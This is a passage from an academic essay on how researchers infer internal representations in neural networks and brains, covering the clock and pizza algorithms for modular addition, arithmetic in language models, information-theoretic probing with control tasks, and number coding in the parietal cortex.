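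Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that small transformers trained on this task place the numbers around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways of using that circle. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds angles. Modulo 7, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, so 4 is at 205.7° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their sum is 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. To do this with coordinates, a network can use identities such as

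cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which require it to multiply values from one input by values from the other.

The "pizza" algorithm starts by averaging the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the point is on, much like finding a slice of a pizza. For example, 4 and 5 add up to 2 modulo 7, and their average lies at 231.4°. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their average lies at 51.4°, on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre. This algorithm needs an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easy to compute with units that replace negative numbers with zero.

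For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. The table gives the factor for three sums that all equal 2 modulo 7.

| Inputs | Clock: score for 2 | Clock: next-best score | Pizza: score for 2 | Pizza: next-best score |
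|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 3 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms give the right answer every time, but for 3 + 6 the pizza algorithm scores the right answer only slightly above the alternatives, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle. A network that uses it should be less confident about such pairs, and more likely to get them wrong if anything disturbs it. Because the pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two input vectors, the same small change to either vector should also have the same effect on the output, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one input depends on the other.

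Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions with p = 59 on two small transformers, one with learnable attention and one with fixed attention that weighted its inputs equally. The effects of changing the two inputs had an average similarity of 99.37% in the fixed-attention network and 33.36% in the other. The fixed-attention network's confidence depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When the researchers reduced its input vectors to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because two inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another.

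### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two seemingly different algorithms that similar networks learned from the same data are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

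A prime has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a network can do something similar with approximate groups. Suppose the answer modulo 7 is 2. Units that follow a circle with the numbers in their usual order might favour 1, 2 and 3. On another circle, where consecutive numbers are two steps apart, the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6, so units that follow it might favour 5, 2 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues found units of this kind in networks of several designs and depths, and showed that the number of different circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the process as a majority vote, and shows that each unit's contribution is biased but that enough varied units together pick out the correct answer.

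In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and say that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the first layer of units after attention in networks trained by Zhong and colleagues. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance for units that followed the same circle, and the points formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed and learnable attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure. A different design, which receives the two input vectors side by side instead of added together, kept separate information about each number.

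The argument assumes that each of these units responds to a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for each input. This was a good approximation in the networks studied, but training doesn't guarantee it. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single unit trained on the task need not converge to one frequency.

The new evidence makes a sharp distinction between clock and pizza networks hard to defend. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured are still real, but whether they amount to different algorithms depends on how finely we describe the steps. Described coarsely, the units in all these networks represent which group of candidates contains the answer. A finer description would also specify whether the vector after attention represents the sum itself or an average that also varies with the distance between the inputs.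 Both descriptions fit Marr's algorithmic level, so a claim that two systems use the same algorithm needs to specify how finely the steps are described.

### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' activations for a number are well described by a straight line combined with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, a shape they call a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, for instance, 27 and 37 are at the same point.

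Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a clock algorithm. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the final token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. To test the helix, they ran the model on one sum and inserted a fitted helix for a number from a second sum. This raised the score of the second sum's answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual activations and 3.09 when they inserted a fit made of powers of the number.

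This is good evidence that the model uses something like the helix. The evidence for the clock algorithm is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that turns two helices into one, which is the step where the clock and pizza algorithms differ.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire found the same kind of mechanism in an unexpected task, calculating with months. When Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It could have moved halfway round a circle of months instead, but an algorithm that did this would not need a state that represents 14.

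Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a very different conclusion, although two of their four models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as both inputs being odd. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance, and the team classified 91% of the most important units as heuristics. Their criterion was fairly lenient, since it required only that the problems that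 activated a unit overlap by more than 60% with those the rule predicted.

The two accounts may partly describe the same units in different words. For example, a unit that responds to odd numbers could be reading the circle of period 2. The accounts differ mainly on whether there is a shared state for the sum, which some layers build and others read. If there is, changing that state from 42 to 43 should change the answer whatever the original numbers were. If each rule contributes to the answer separately, no single change should work so generally.

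Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, does addition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find its last digit. The second path includes a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers that end in 5. If the estimate is in the nineties, the only answer that fits both paths is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

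The model presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to do addition in whatever way made its predictions more accurate. A model's description of its method is therefore a useful source of candidate algorithms, but it needs testing like any other proposal. Researchers who believed the description in this case would have looked for a carry that the traced paths did not use.

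Longer sums do need something like a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must allow for carries from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. Their proposal is that it estimates a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In the sum 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The quantity relevant to the hundreds column is

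14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51,

so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it should make few mistakes near 1.51 but many near 1.98, where a small overestimate turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. Wen and colleagues found this pattern of errors, and the final-layer activations also varied smoothly with the predicted quantity. The smooth variation is a correlation, so by itself it doesn't prove that the model computes the quantity and rounds it. The pattern of errors is more telling, because a carry that could only be 0, 1 or 2 would give no reason to expect it.

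A system can also learn an explicit carry if its training encourages one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The activations at each space encoded the carry into the next digit. This is compatible with the evidence for heuristics, which comes from large general models whose training did not require them to carry systematically. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact procedures and cruder rules often coexist in one model. This seems the most likely explanation for arithmetic, though *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how the parts work together.

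### If there is no compact algorithm

Suppose that some model adds using only the bag of heuristics. The model could still have internal representations, because Shea's procedure requires an algorithm that matches the internal workings, and the algorithm need not be short or elegant. But the contents would be different. A unit might represent that the result lies between 150 and 180, and nothing before the final scores would represent the exact result. Even if a researcher could train a decoder to extract the carry, the carry would not help explain how the model adds.

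The contents would probably also be narrower. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important units for each arithmetic operation were important only for that operation. We may therefore learn nothing about how the model represents size in general from a unit that tracks the size of a result in subtraction. Mistakes would also be harder to interpret, since one unit can be wrong about the range while the others still determine the answer.

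One extreme is a table that stores a separate answer for every pair of inputs. For numbers from 0 to 99, it would need 10,000 entries. It would have no intermediate variables, so an intermediate state could represent only the inputs and the answer. Judging whether two items are the same or different could also work this way if there were few enough items. Heuristics fall between this table and column addition because each rule covers many sums, including some that were not in the model's training data.

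Shea accepts that content explains more in some systems than in others. In a model with a very large collection of very narrow rules, content might add little to a description of the mechanism, as with his wheeled device.

### Inferring states that nobody has measured

Researchers often propose internal states long before they can record them. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner objected that psychologists build ideas out of the behaviour the ideas are then supposed to explain. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa defends the practice in *The Evidence for Representations*. He calls it abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence.

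Aizawa's main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning explanation of how nerve cells produce impulses, which he argues relied on abduction. A general ban on inferring unobserved things would therefore rule out some of the most admired work in biology. He also describes how abduction from behaviour can be used alongside recordings. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps to explain how they found their way through mazes. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded hippocampal cells that they took to represent the rat's position and orientation.

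Thomson and Piccinini (2018) think this concedes too much to the sceptics. In their view, neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are no more hypothetical than neurons. Aizawa doubts that the contrast between observing and hypothesising is so sharp. A researcher infers a firing rate from a trace on a recording device, and may then infer a representation from the correlation between that rate and something in the environment. The mirror-neuron dispute supports him, because researchers who agree about the firing still disagree about what it represents.

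The example of Hodgkin and Huxley shows that abduction can be respectable, but not that any particular inference from behaviour is a good one. Aizawa distinguishes abduction from a method for choosing among rival explanations, and he leaves open what limits it should have. The cases above imply one limit, which is that if two algorithms produce the same behaviour, we cannot tell from that behaviour which one's variables are inside the system. A barn owl and a guinea pig may both turn towards a sound using different algorithms, and a model may add 36 and 59 correctly with or without carrying the 1. Better experiments on behaviour can separate some rivals. For example, ants walking on stilts overshoot their nest, which suggests that they keep track of their steps.

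Recordings can distinguish between other proposed algorithms, but only if we know what would count as a match between a proposed state and a recorded one. Aizawa admits that there is no theory of this yet. Tolman's cognitive maps and O'Keefe's place cells illustrate the difficulty. A map that could guide a rat along a new route must contain relations between places, but a cell that fires in one place does not by itself show that the rat's brain uses such relations.

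## Measuring what information an internal state carries

An algorithm gives researchers a list of variables to look for. To judge which of two displays contains more dots, for example, the brain might estimate the number of dots in each display directly, or it might estimate their density and the area they fill and multiply the two, which gives the same answer. Researchers can calculate the number, density and area for every display and search for internal states that vary with each. They can do the same with the carry in each sum when a language model does addition. Both searches need a measure of how much a state reveals about a variable, and information theory provides one.

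### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable s measures how uncertain we are about its value before we look:

H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the possible values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is easier to guess, and its entropy is only 0.72 bits.

The conditional entropy H(s | r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains once we know some other variable r. Mutual information is the difference that knowing r makes:

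I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r).

Mutual information is symmetric, so r carries as much information about s as s does about r, and it is zero only when the two are statistically independent. It also captures relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. For example, a neuron that fires for very few dots and for very many, but not for numbers in between, could have no linear correlation with the number of dots and still carry a lot of information about it.

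*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to define three relations that neuroscientists look for when they claim that a response represents a feature. Let s be the feature of interest, r the neural response and n some other feature.

- Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), the share of our uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
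- Specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature explains.
- Invariance to n is 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s). It equals 1 when n explains none of the variability in the response that remains once we know s.

Each runs from 0 to 1. A group of neurons that always distinguishes faces from houses, but whose firing also varies with the animal's alertness, has perfect sensitivity to that distinction but low specificity. Real responses rarely score 1, because neurons are noisy and representations can be inaccurate. The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the brain uses the information downstream. Establishing this requires causal evidence.

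High sensitivity alone is weak evidence that a region represents a feature. Information about a stimulus cannot increase along a causal chain, so the eye carries at least as much information about whose face is in view as any later region that depends on it. Specificity and invariance, however, tend to increase along the chain. Pohl and colleagues note that a sophisticated decoder can identify an object's category from early visual areas, but activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual region, is much more specific to category and changes less when the object turns.

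### Ripe apples and red apples

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers search for a neural response that represents ripeness. Suppose there are 100 apples and a cell fires for every red apple and no green one.

| | Red (cell fires) | Green (cell silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 40 | 10 |
| Unripe | 10 | 40 |

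Half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is 1 bit. When the cell fires, 40 of the 50 possible apples are ripe, and the remaining uncertainty is that of the 80% coin, 0.72 bits. It is the same when the cell is silent. The cell's sensitivity to ripeness is therefore

(1 − 0.72)/1 = 0.28.

Anyone who guessed "ripe" whenever the cell fired, and "unripe" otherwise, would be right about 80 apples out of 100.

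The cell fires for all 50 red apples, 10 of which are unripe, and for none of the 50 green apples, 10 of which are ripe. Its response therefore can't distinguish ripe from unripe among apples of the same colour, so the information about ripeness given colour, I(s; r | n), is exactly zero. The cell's invariance to colour is also zero, because colour explains all the variation in firing among apples of the same ripeness.

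A researcher who never recorded colour would know only the first result. Testing ten thousand apples instead of a hundred would make the figure of 0.28 more precise but just as misleading. Researchers can hold a feature fixed in the analysis only if they measured it. A better experiment would use a variety that is often green when ripe. With 25 apples in each of the four combinations of colour and ripeness, the cell's measured sensitivity to ripeness would fall to zero without any correction, even if the researcher did not know that colour mattered.

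At the other extreme, if every ripe apple were red and every unripe one green, no analysis could separate colour from ripeness. Once we knew an apple's colour, we would also know its ripeness, so the cell's activity could not reduce our uncertainty any further. The mirror-neuron recordings described earlier have this problem, since each object had its own trained grip.

Testing features one at a time can also miss a cell that responds to a combination of them. Suppose again that there are 25 apples of each kind, and that a cell fires only for ripe green apples and unripe red ones. Its firing carries no information about ripeness or colour individually, but if we already know the colour, we can determine the ripeness from whether the cell fires. A researcher who tested only ripeness and colour separately would wrongly conclude that the cell carried no information about the apples.

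### Training and testing a decoder

We can count cases for one cell and four kinds of apple, but doing so for hundreds of neurons would take far more data than anyone can collect, so researchers usually train a decoder instead. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026) is a typical example. The researchers showed two monkeys between one and five dots, or an Arabic numeral from 1 to 5 whose meaning the monkeys had learned. After a one-second delay, the monkeys had to release a handle that many times. The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral intraparietal area, deep in a groove of the parietal cortex, and tried to decode the number from the activity during the delay.

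1. They took 20 correct trials for each of the five numbers, 100 in all, and described each trial by the average firing rates of 246 neurons.
2. They set 10 of the trials aside.
3. They trained a linear classifier on the other 90. It adjusts the weight it gives to each neuron until it separates the five numbers as well as it can.
4. They used the classifier to predict the number in the 10 trials that it had not seen, and repeated the process until every trial had been in the test set.
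5. They ran the whole procedure 1,000 times with different random selections of trials, and also with shuffled labels to find out how well a decoder would do by chance.

The fourth step is essential because, with 246 firing rates and only 90 examples, a linear classifier can nearly always find weights that fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on unseen trials shows that the pattern it found holds beyond those examples. The decoder was right 66.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. It classified nearly every "one" correctly but only about half of the "fives", and most of its mistakes were off by one.

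A decoder's accuracy is more informative when the decoder is tested on a different kind of trial from those it was trained on. Seidler and colleagues trained one decoder on dots and tested it on numerals, and it was right 60.3% of the time. Another, trained on numerals and tested on dots, was right 58.2% of the time. A signal of how much of the screen was black could not explain these results, because a printed 5 doesn't cover five times the area of a printed 1. The test doesn't rule out other explanations. On every correct trial, the number the monkey saw was also the number of movements it was about to make, so the decoder could have been using a signal of the planned movements. Larger numbers were also harder. One monkey succeeded on 97% of trials with one dot and 42% with five, so a signal of how likely a reward was would also carry information about number (although it wouldn't easily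 explain why some neurons fired most for three).

A decoder can also provide a numerical estimate of information. If it gives a probability for each possible answer, its loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the right answer. With enough test data, this loss is at least H(s | r), so H(s) minus the loss is at most the true mutual information. As Harding points out, a successful decoder therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information. In the apple example, the ideal decoder gives "ripe" a probability of 80% when the cell fires and 20% when it doesn't, and recovers the full 0.28 bits. A decoder that gives 60% and 40% instead makes the same guesses, but its loss is 0.85 bits, so its estimate is 0.15 bits. Because the estimate depends on how good the decoder is, it is risky to conclude that a state carries more information about one feature than about another.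 The decoder for the other feature may have been worse.

### Decoders that learn the task themselves

If the aim is only to estimate the information a state carries, a more powerful decoder is better, as long as the researcher tests it on unseen data. But a powerful decoder can also compute things that the system under study never computed. For example, a decoder can usually recover the input words from a language model's activations. With enough training, it could learn grammar itself and use those words to report the parts of speech, even if the model didn't use grammar.

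In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to test whether a decoder can succeed by memorising a tag for each word. They trained decoders to assign words one of 45 grammatical tags using the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a decoder can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as the decoder's accuracy on the grammatical tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

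| Decoder | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger decoder scored a tenth of a percentage point higher on the real task but could memorise far more, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

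Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear decoder predicted part-of-speech tags slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). A similar decoder reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of the network with untrained layers, with a selectivity of 20.6. The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that decoders do well on that layer partly because words are easier to identify there, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its tag.

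Control tasks have faced two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control, so the two tasks differ in more than the presence of grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the decoder, and selectivity does not cleanly separate their contributions. These objections make it hard to treat selectivity as a measure of anything in particular. It is still useful as a warning, because a decoder that can learn random tags almost perfectly could have learned the real ones in the same way.

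Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity in its original form, but many now design the control around the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained decoders to separate successful from failed states in two language models. If success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, a decoder could have scored well just by working out a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate the same, which effectively held position fixed, as the apple example did with colour. All 50 real decoders beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is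 1.

Surface wording is another common shortcut. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a second classifier on short sequences of letters from the text, without the model's activations, to test how well these sequences alone could predict the label. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested whether moral and immoral sentences could be told apart when both sentences in a pair contained the same morally loaded verb. A classifier that used single words scored 0.63, while a decoder that used the model's activations scored 0.85, even on sentence constructions absent from its training.

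### Comparing patterns of activity

Representational similarity analysis measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The results form a table with a row and a column for each stimulus. If a region responds to the colour of apples, its patterns for ripe and unripe red apples should be similar, and its patterns for red and green apples should differ. If it responds to ripeness instead, its patterns for ripe and unripe red apples should differ.

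The method has two advantages over a single decoder. Because the table doesn't refer to particular neurons, researchers can compare regions, people, species and artificial networks that have no units in common. They can also predict the table that each of several features would produce and fit all the predictions at once, which shows what each feature explains that the others don't.

Researchers usually average over many presentations of each stimulus before they compare patterns, and Pohl and colleagues note that averaging removes variation unrelated to the stimulus. The table can therefore show sensitivity and invariance but is a poor measure of specificity.

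### Number in the parietal cortex

Neurons that respond selectively to number are a good test of these methods because number is hard to separate from other properties of a stimulus. In the monkeys that released a handle, 85 of the 247 neurons that Seidler and colleagues recorded were selective for number during the delay, whether the cue was dots or a numeral. Each fired most for one number and less for numbers further away. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found that firing in a neighbouring region instead changed steadily as the number of dots increased from 2 to 32. They report that this did not depend on the size, density or colour of the dots.

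Controlling for one confound can create another. For example, adding dots to a display increases their total area unless the dots shrink. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* reports a correlation of −0.89 between the size of each dot and the logarithm of the number of dots in displays that keep total area constant.

Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, addressed several confounds together. They scanned 20 adults with a powerful form of functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The displays covered all 18 combinations of three numbers of dots (6, 10 or 17), three average dot sizes and two field sizes. This design also weakens the correlation between number and the features that depend on it, such as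 total area and density. For example, 17 of the smallest dots cover slightly less total area than 6 of the largest, and 10 dots in the larger field are less dense than 6 in the smaller one. Participants had to remember the number of dots in some blocks of trials and their average size in others. They were about equally accurate on both tasks, at 86% for number and 85% for size.

Decoders could distinguish the numbers of dots using activity from every region tested, from V1, the first cortical stage of visual processing, to the parietal cortex. In the parietal regions, accuracy was almost 70% when people attended to number and about 60% when they attended to size. In the early visual areas, it was close to 62% in both tasks. But this analysis pooled all the displays with the same number of dots, so the decoders might have relied partly on density or total area.

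Castaldi and colleagues therefore turned to representational similarity analysis. For each region, they calculated the dissimilarity of all 153 pairs of displays and modelled it as

dissimilarity ≈ β₀ + β₁(number) + β₂(dot size) + β₃(field area) + β₄(total dot area) + β₅(density),

where each term in brackets is how far apart the two displays are on that feature, on a logarithmic scale. The weight β₁ then reflects only what number explains over and above the other four features. It was above zero in every region and in both tasks. When people attended to number, it was higher in the parietal cortex and the areas leading to it than in the early visual areas, although the difference was statistically clear only for the intermediate areas. Attending to number raised the weight of number but did not significantly change the weights of the other features.

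Attention to number strengthened the signal for number. If people judged number by multiplying density and area, it should have strengthened the signals for density and area instead. However, multiplying density and area also produces a number in the end, so a number signal in the parietal cortex fits both of the algorithms we started with. The evidence against multiplication depends more on the number signals at earlier stages, which are less certain.

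When the researchers left total dot area and density out of the model, number appeared to explain more, especially in the early visual areas. Some of the effect attributed to number was probably due to the missing features. The full model could have the same problem with a sixth feature. A plausible candidate is Fourier power, which measures how strongly brightness varies across an image at different spatial scales. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* reports that, at a fixed contrast, total Fourier power closely follows the number of dots and is little affected by their size or spacing, so varying size and spacing does little to separate it from number.

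One way to separate number from Fourier power is to make the dots fainter, which reduces Fourier power without changing their number. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* didn't vary contrast, but other research has firmly established that responses in V1 weaken as contrast falls. The paper concludes that early visual responses probably follow Fourier power. Contrast barely affects the first areas where it found responses tuned to particular numbers, so Fourier power is less likely to explain the responses from there onward.

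Doubts also remain about the parietal cortex. Pohl and colleagues cite a scanning experiment in which the number that a parietal location responded to most changed with the size of the items, a failure of invariance. They suggest that the region may carry a mixture of quantities by default and a purer signal of number when the task requires it, which fits the results of Castaldi and colleagues fairly well. A separate question is whether people and monkeys rely on this signal to judge number, and *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* gives reason to doubt that they do.

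### What positive and null results license

When a decoder beats its controls on unseen data, we can conclude that the state carries information about the property, or about something that accompanied the property in those stimuli. This makes the state a candidate for one of an algorithm's variables, but doesn't settle what it represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a V1 cell that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface, and nothing in its firing singles out one of these as what it represents.

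A null result supports a weaker conclusion than a positive one, because it shows only that one decoder, with a certain amount of data from one place and time, found nothing. The information may be in a form that the decoder could not detect or in a combination of features that nobody tested, or the signal may have been too weak for the number of examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates how strong a signal must be for a linear decoder to detect it. A null result is good evidence of absence only if a signal large enough to matter would have been above that threshold.

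Earlier scanning experiments had failed to find information about number in the parietal cortex. Castaldi and colleagues suggest that this was because those participants were watching for changes in the dots' colour and the scanners were less sensitive. More surprisingly, their own full analysis found no effect of average dot size in any region, even while people were judging size and getting 85% of their answers right. The participants' brains must have carried information about size, and most of what the eye sends to the cortex passes through V1, one of the regions analysed, so the method must have missed it.

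## Testing whether later stages can read the information and use it

A decoder trained on 246 parietal neurons can work out how many dots a monkey has seen, but the monkey's brain contains no such decoder. Its later stages have only the connections that run to them from those neurons, and they may do nothing with the number signal at all. Baker and colleagues therefore separate four things that people can mean when they say that an internal state represents a property:

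- The state carries information about the property.
- The information is relevant to the system's goals.
- The information is in a usable format, so that a later stage could extract it.
- The system actually uses it, meaning that the state affects later processing or behaviour.

A rat looking for food in a maze might have brain cells that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. Later stages could easily extract this information, but it is irrelevant unless the rat can climb out. The signals that leave the rat's eyes carry information about which objects are in view. This is relevant to almost everything a rat does, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Other cells might clearly signal the direction of the food and still have no effect on where the rat goes.

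### Linear decoding as a test of format

Researchers usually test for a usable format by training a linear decoder. Neurons, like the units of an artificial network, roughly compute a weighted sum of their inputs, so if a weighted sum can separate faces from houses, a single downstream cell could in principle do so in one step. Linear decoders also need less data than more flexible ones.

This test can be too strict. Suppose that one unit, r, is 1 for ripe apples and 0 for unripe ones, and another, c, is 1 for red apples and 0 for green ones. No weighted sum of r and c can separate the ripe green and unripe red apples from the others, so a linear decoder fails. But if φ replaces negative numbers with zero, then

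φ(r + c) − 2φ(r + c − 1)

is 1 for the ripe green and unripe red apples and 0 for the rest. An artificial network needs only two units in the next layer to compute this. Single biological neurons can also do more than add, as Baker and colleagues point out.

The test can also be too lax. A decoder may combine all the recorded neurons with whatever weights work best, but connections in the brain are sparse, and perhaps no cell receives input from all of those neurons. The information also has to reach the later stage in time for that stage to use it.

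In artificial networks, we can partly check from the weights whether a later layer can read a property. If a layer computes h′ = φ(Wh + b), adding a change Δ to h has no effect on h′ when WΔ = 0, which means that Δ lies in the null space of W. A linear decoder can read a property from the null space even though the next layer can't respond to it. In a transformer, each attention head works with only a small subspace of the running vector, as Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, so one head may be able to read a property that another cannot.

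Whether information is usable therefore depends on what is using it. We could say that the retina represents which object is in view, because a decoder, the rest of the person's visual system, can extract this from the retina's signals. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which we could say represents its original contents only for people who have the key. This use of "represents" is coherent, but it hides the difference that the later visual areas make. Information about the object becomes much easier to extract between the retina and the inferotemporal cortex. To describe that change, we have to treat only the next stage of processing as the decoder, rather than everything that follows.

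Neuroscientists often apply this restriction without stating it. Shea observes, for example, that when they dispute whether an area carries information in the rate at which its cells fire or in the timing of their firing relative to a background rhythm, they ask which of these later processes could read. He credits Hunt and colleagues (2012) with making the requirement explicit. They built a model network that chooses between two options and compared its activity with magnetic signals recorded from the brains of people making similar choices. They warned that what an observer can decode may be quite different from "the functional representations in the network, those used by the brain". For instance, when two groups of cells in a network compete, their total activity can vary with the values of the options because those values affect how quickly one group wins. An observer could then decode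 value from the total even if no cell in the network received that total as an input.

### How much use to require

Baker and colleagues think that different projects need different definitions of representation. The loose sense common in machine learning, in which any activation is a representation, is enough for comparing the mathematical properties of a network's layers. Someone building a brain–computer interface needs a signal that a decoder can read, and activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle would be ideal. (Whether the brain itself uses the activity may matter even here, since experiments on macaques suggest that the animals can control such devices mainly with patterns of activity that are already well established.) Similarly, a developer who adapts an image classifier to a new task can benefit from information that the original classifier never used.

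However, these weaker notions can at most show how a system could be doing a task, which is not enough to explain its behaviour. If the cells that signal the direction of the food have no effect on the rat's movements, their content can't explain why it turned left.

In a panel discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao suggested that researchers could keep using "representation" for states that have little to do with mental representation, as long as nobody confused the two meanings. Edouard Machery, another philosopher, thought that neuroscientists already distinguish them. They may do so in conversation, but Baker and colleagues observe that when neuroscientists report a correlation and call it a representation, readers often take this to imply that later regions use the information.

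A state can represent information without affecting behaviour every time. Someone can memorise a phone number and never dial it. The memory still affects other processes in the brain, and it would have guided their fingers if they had needed the number. So we should count a state's effects on other internal processes, and test it in tasks that require the information.

### Judging the direction of motion

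In the best-known tests of whether the brain uses the information its cells carry, monkeys watch a moving pattern and report its direction with an eye movement. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion in particular directions. Cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular place, and during these tasks their firing gradually rises or falls as evidence for one answer builds up. Many researchers concluded that MT supplies the evidence about motion and that LIP accumulates it into a decision.

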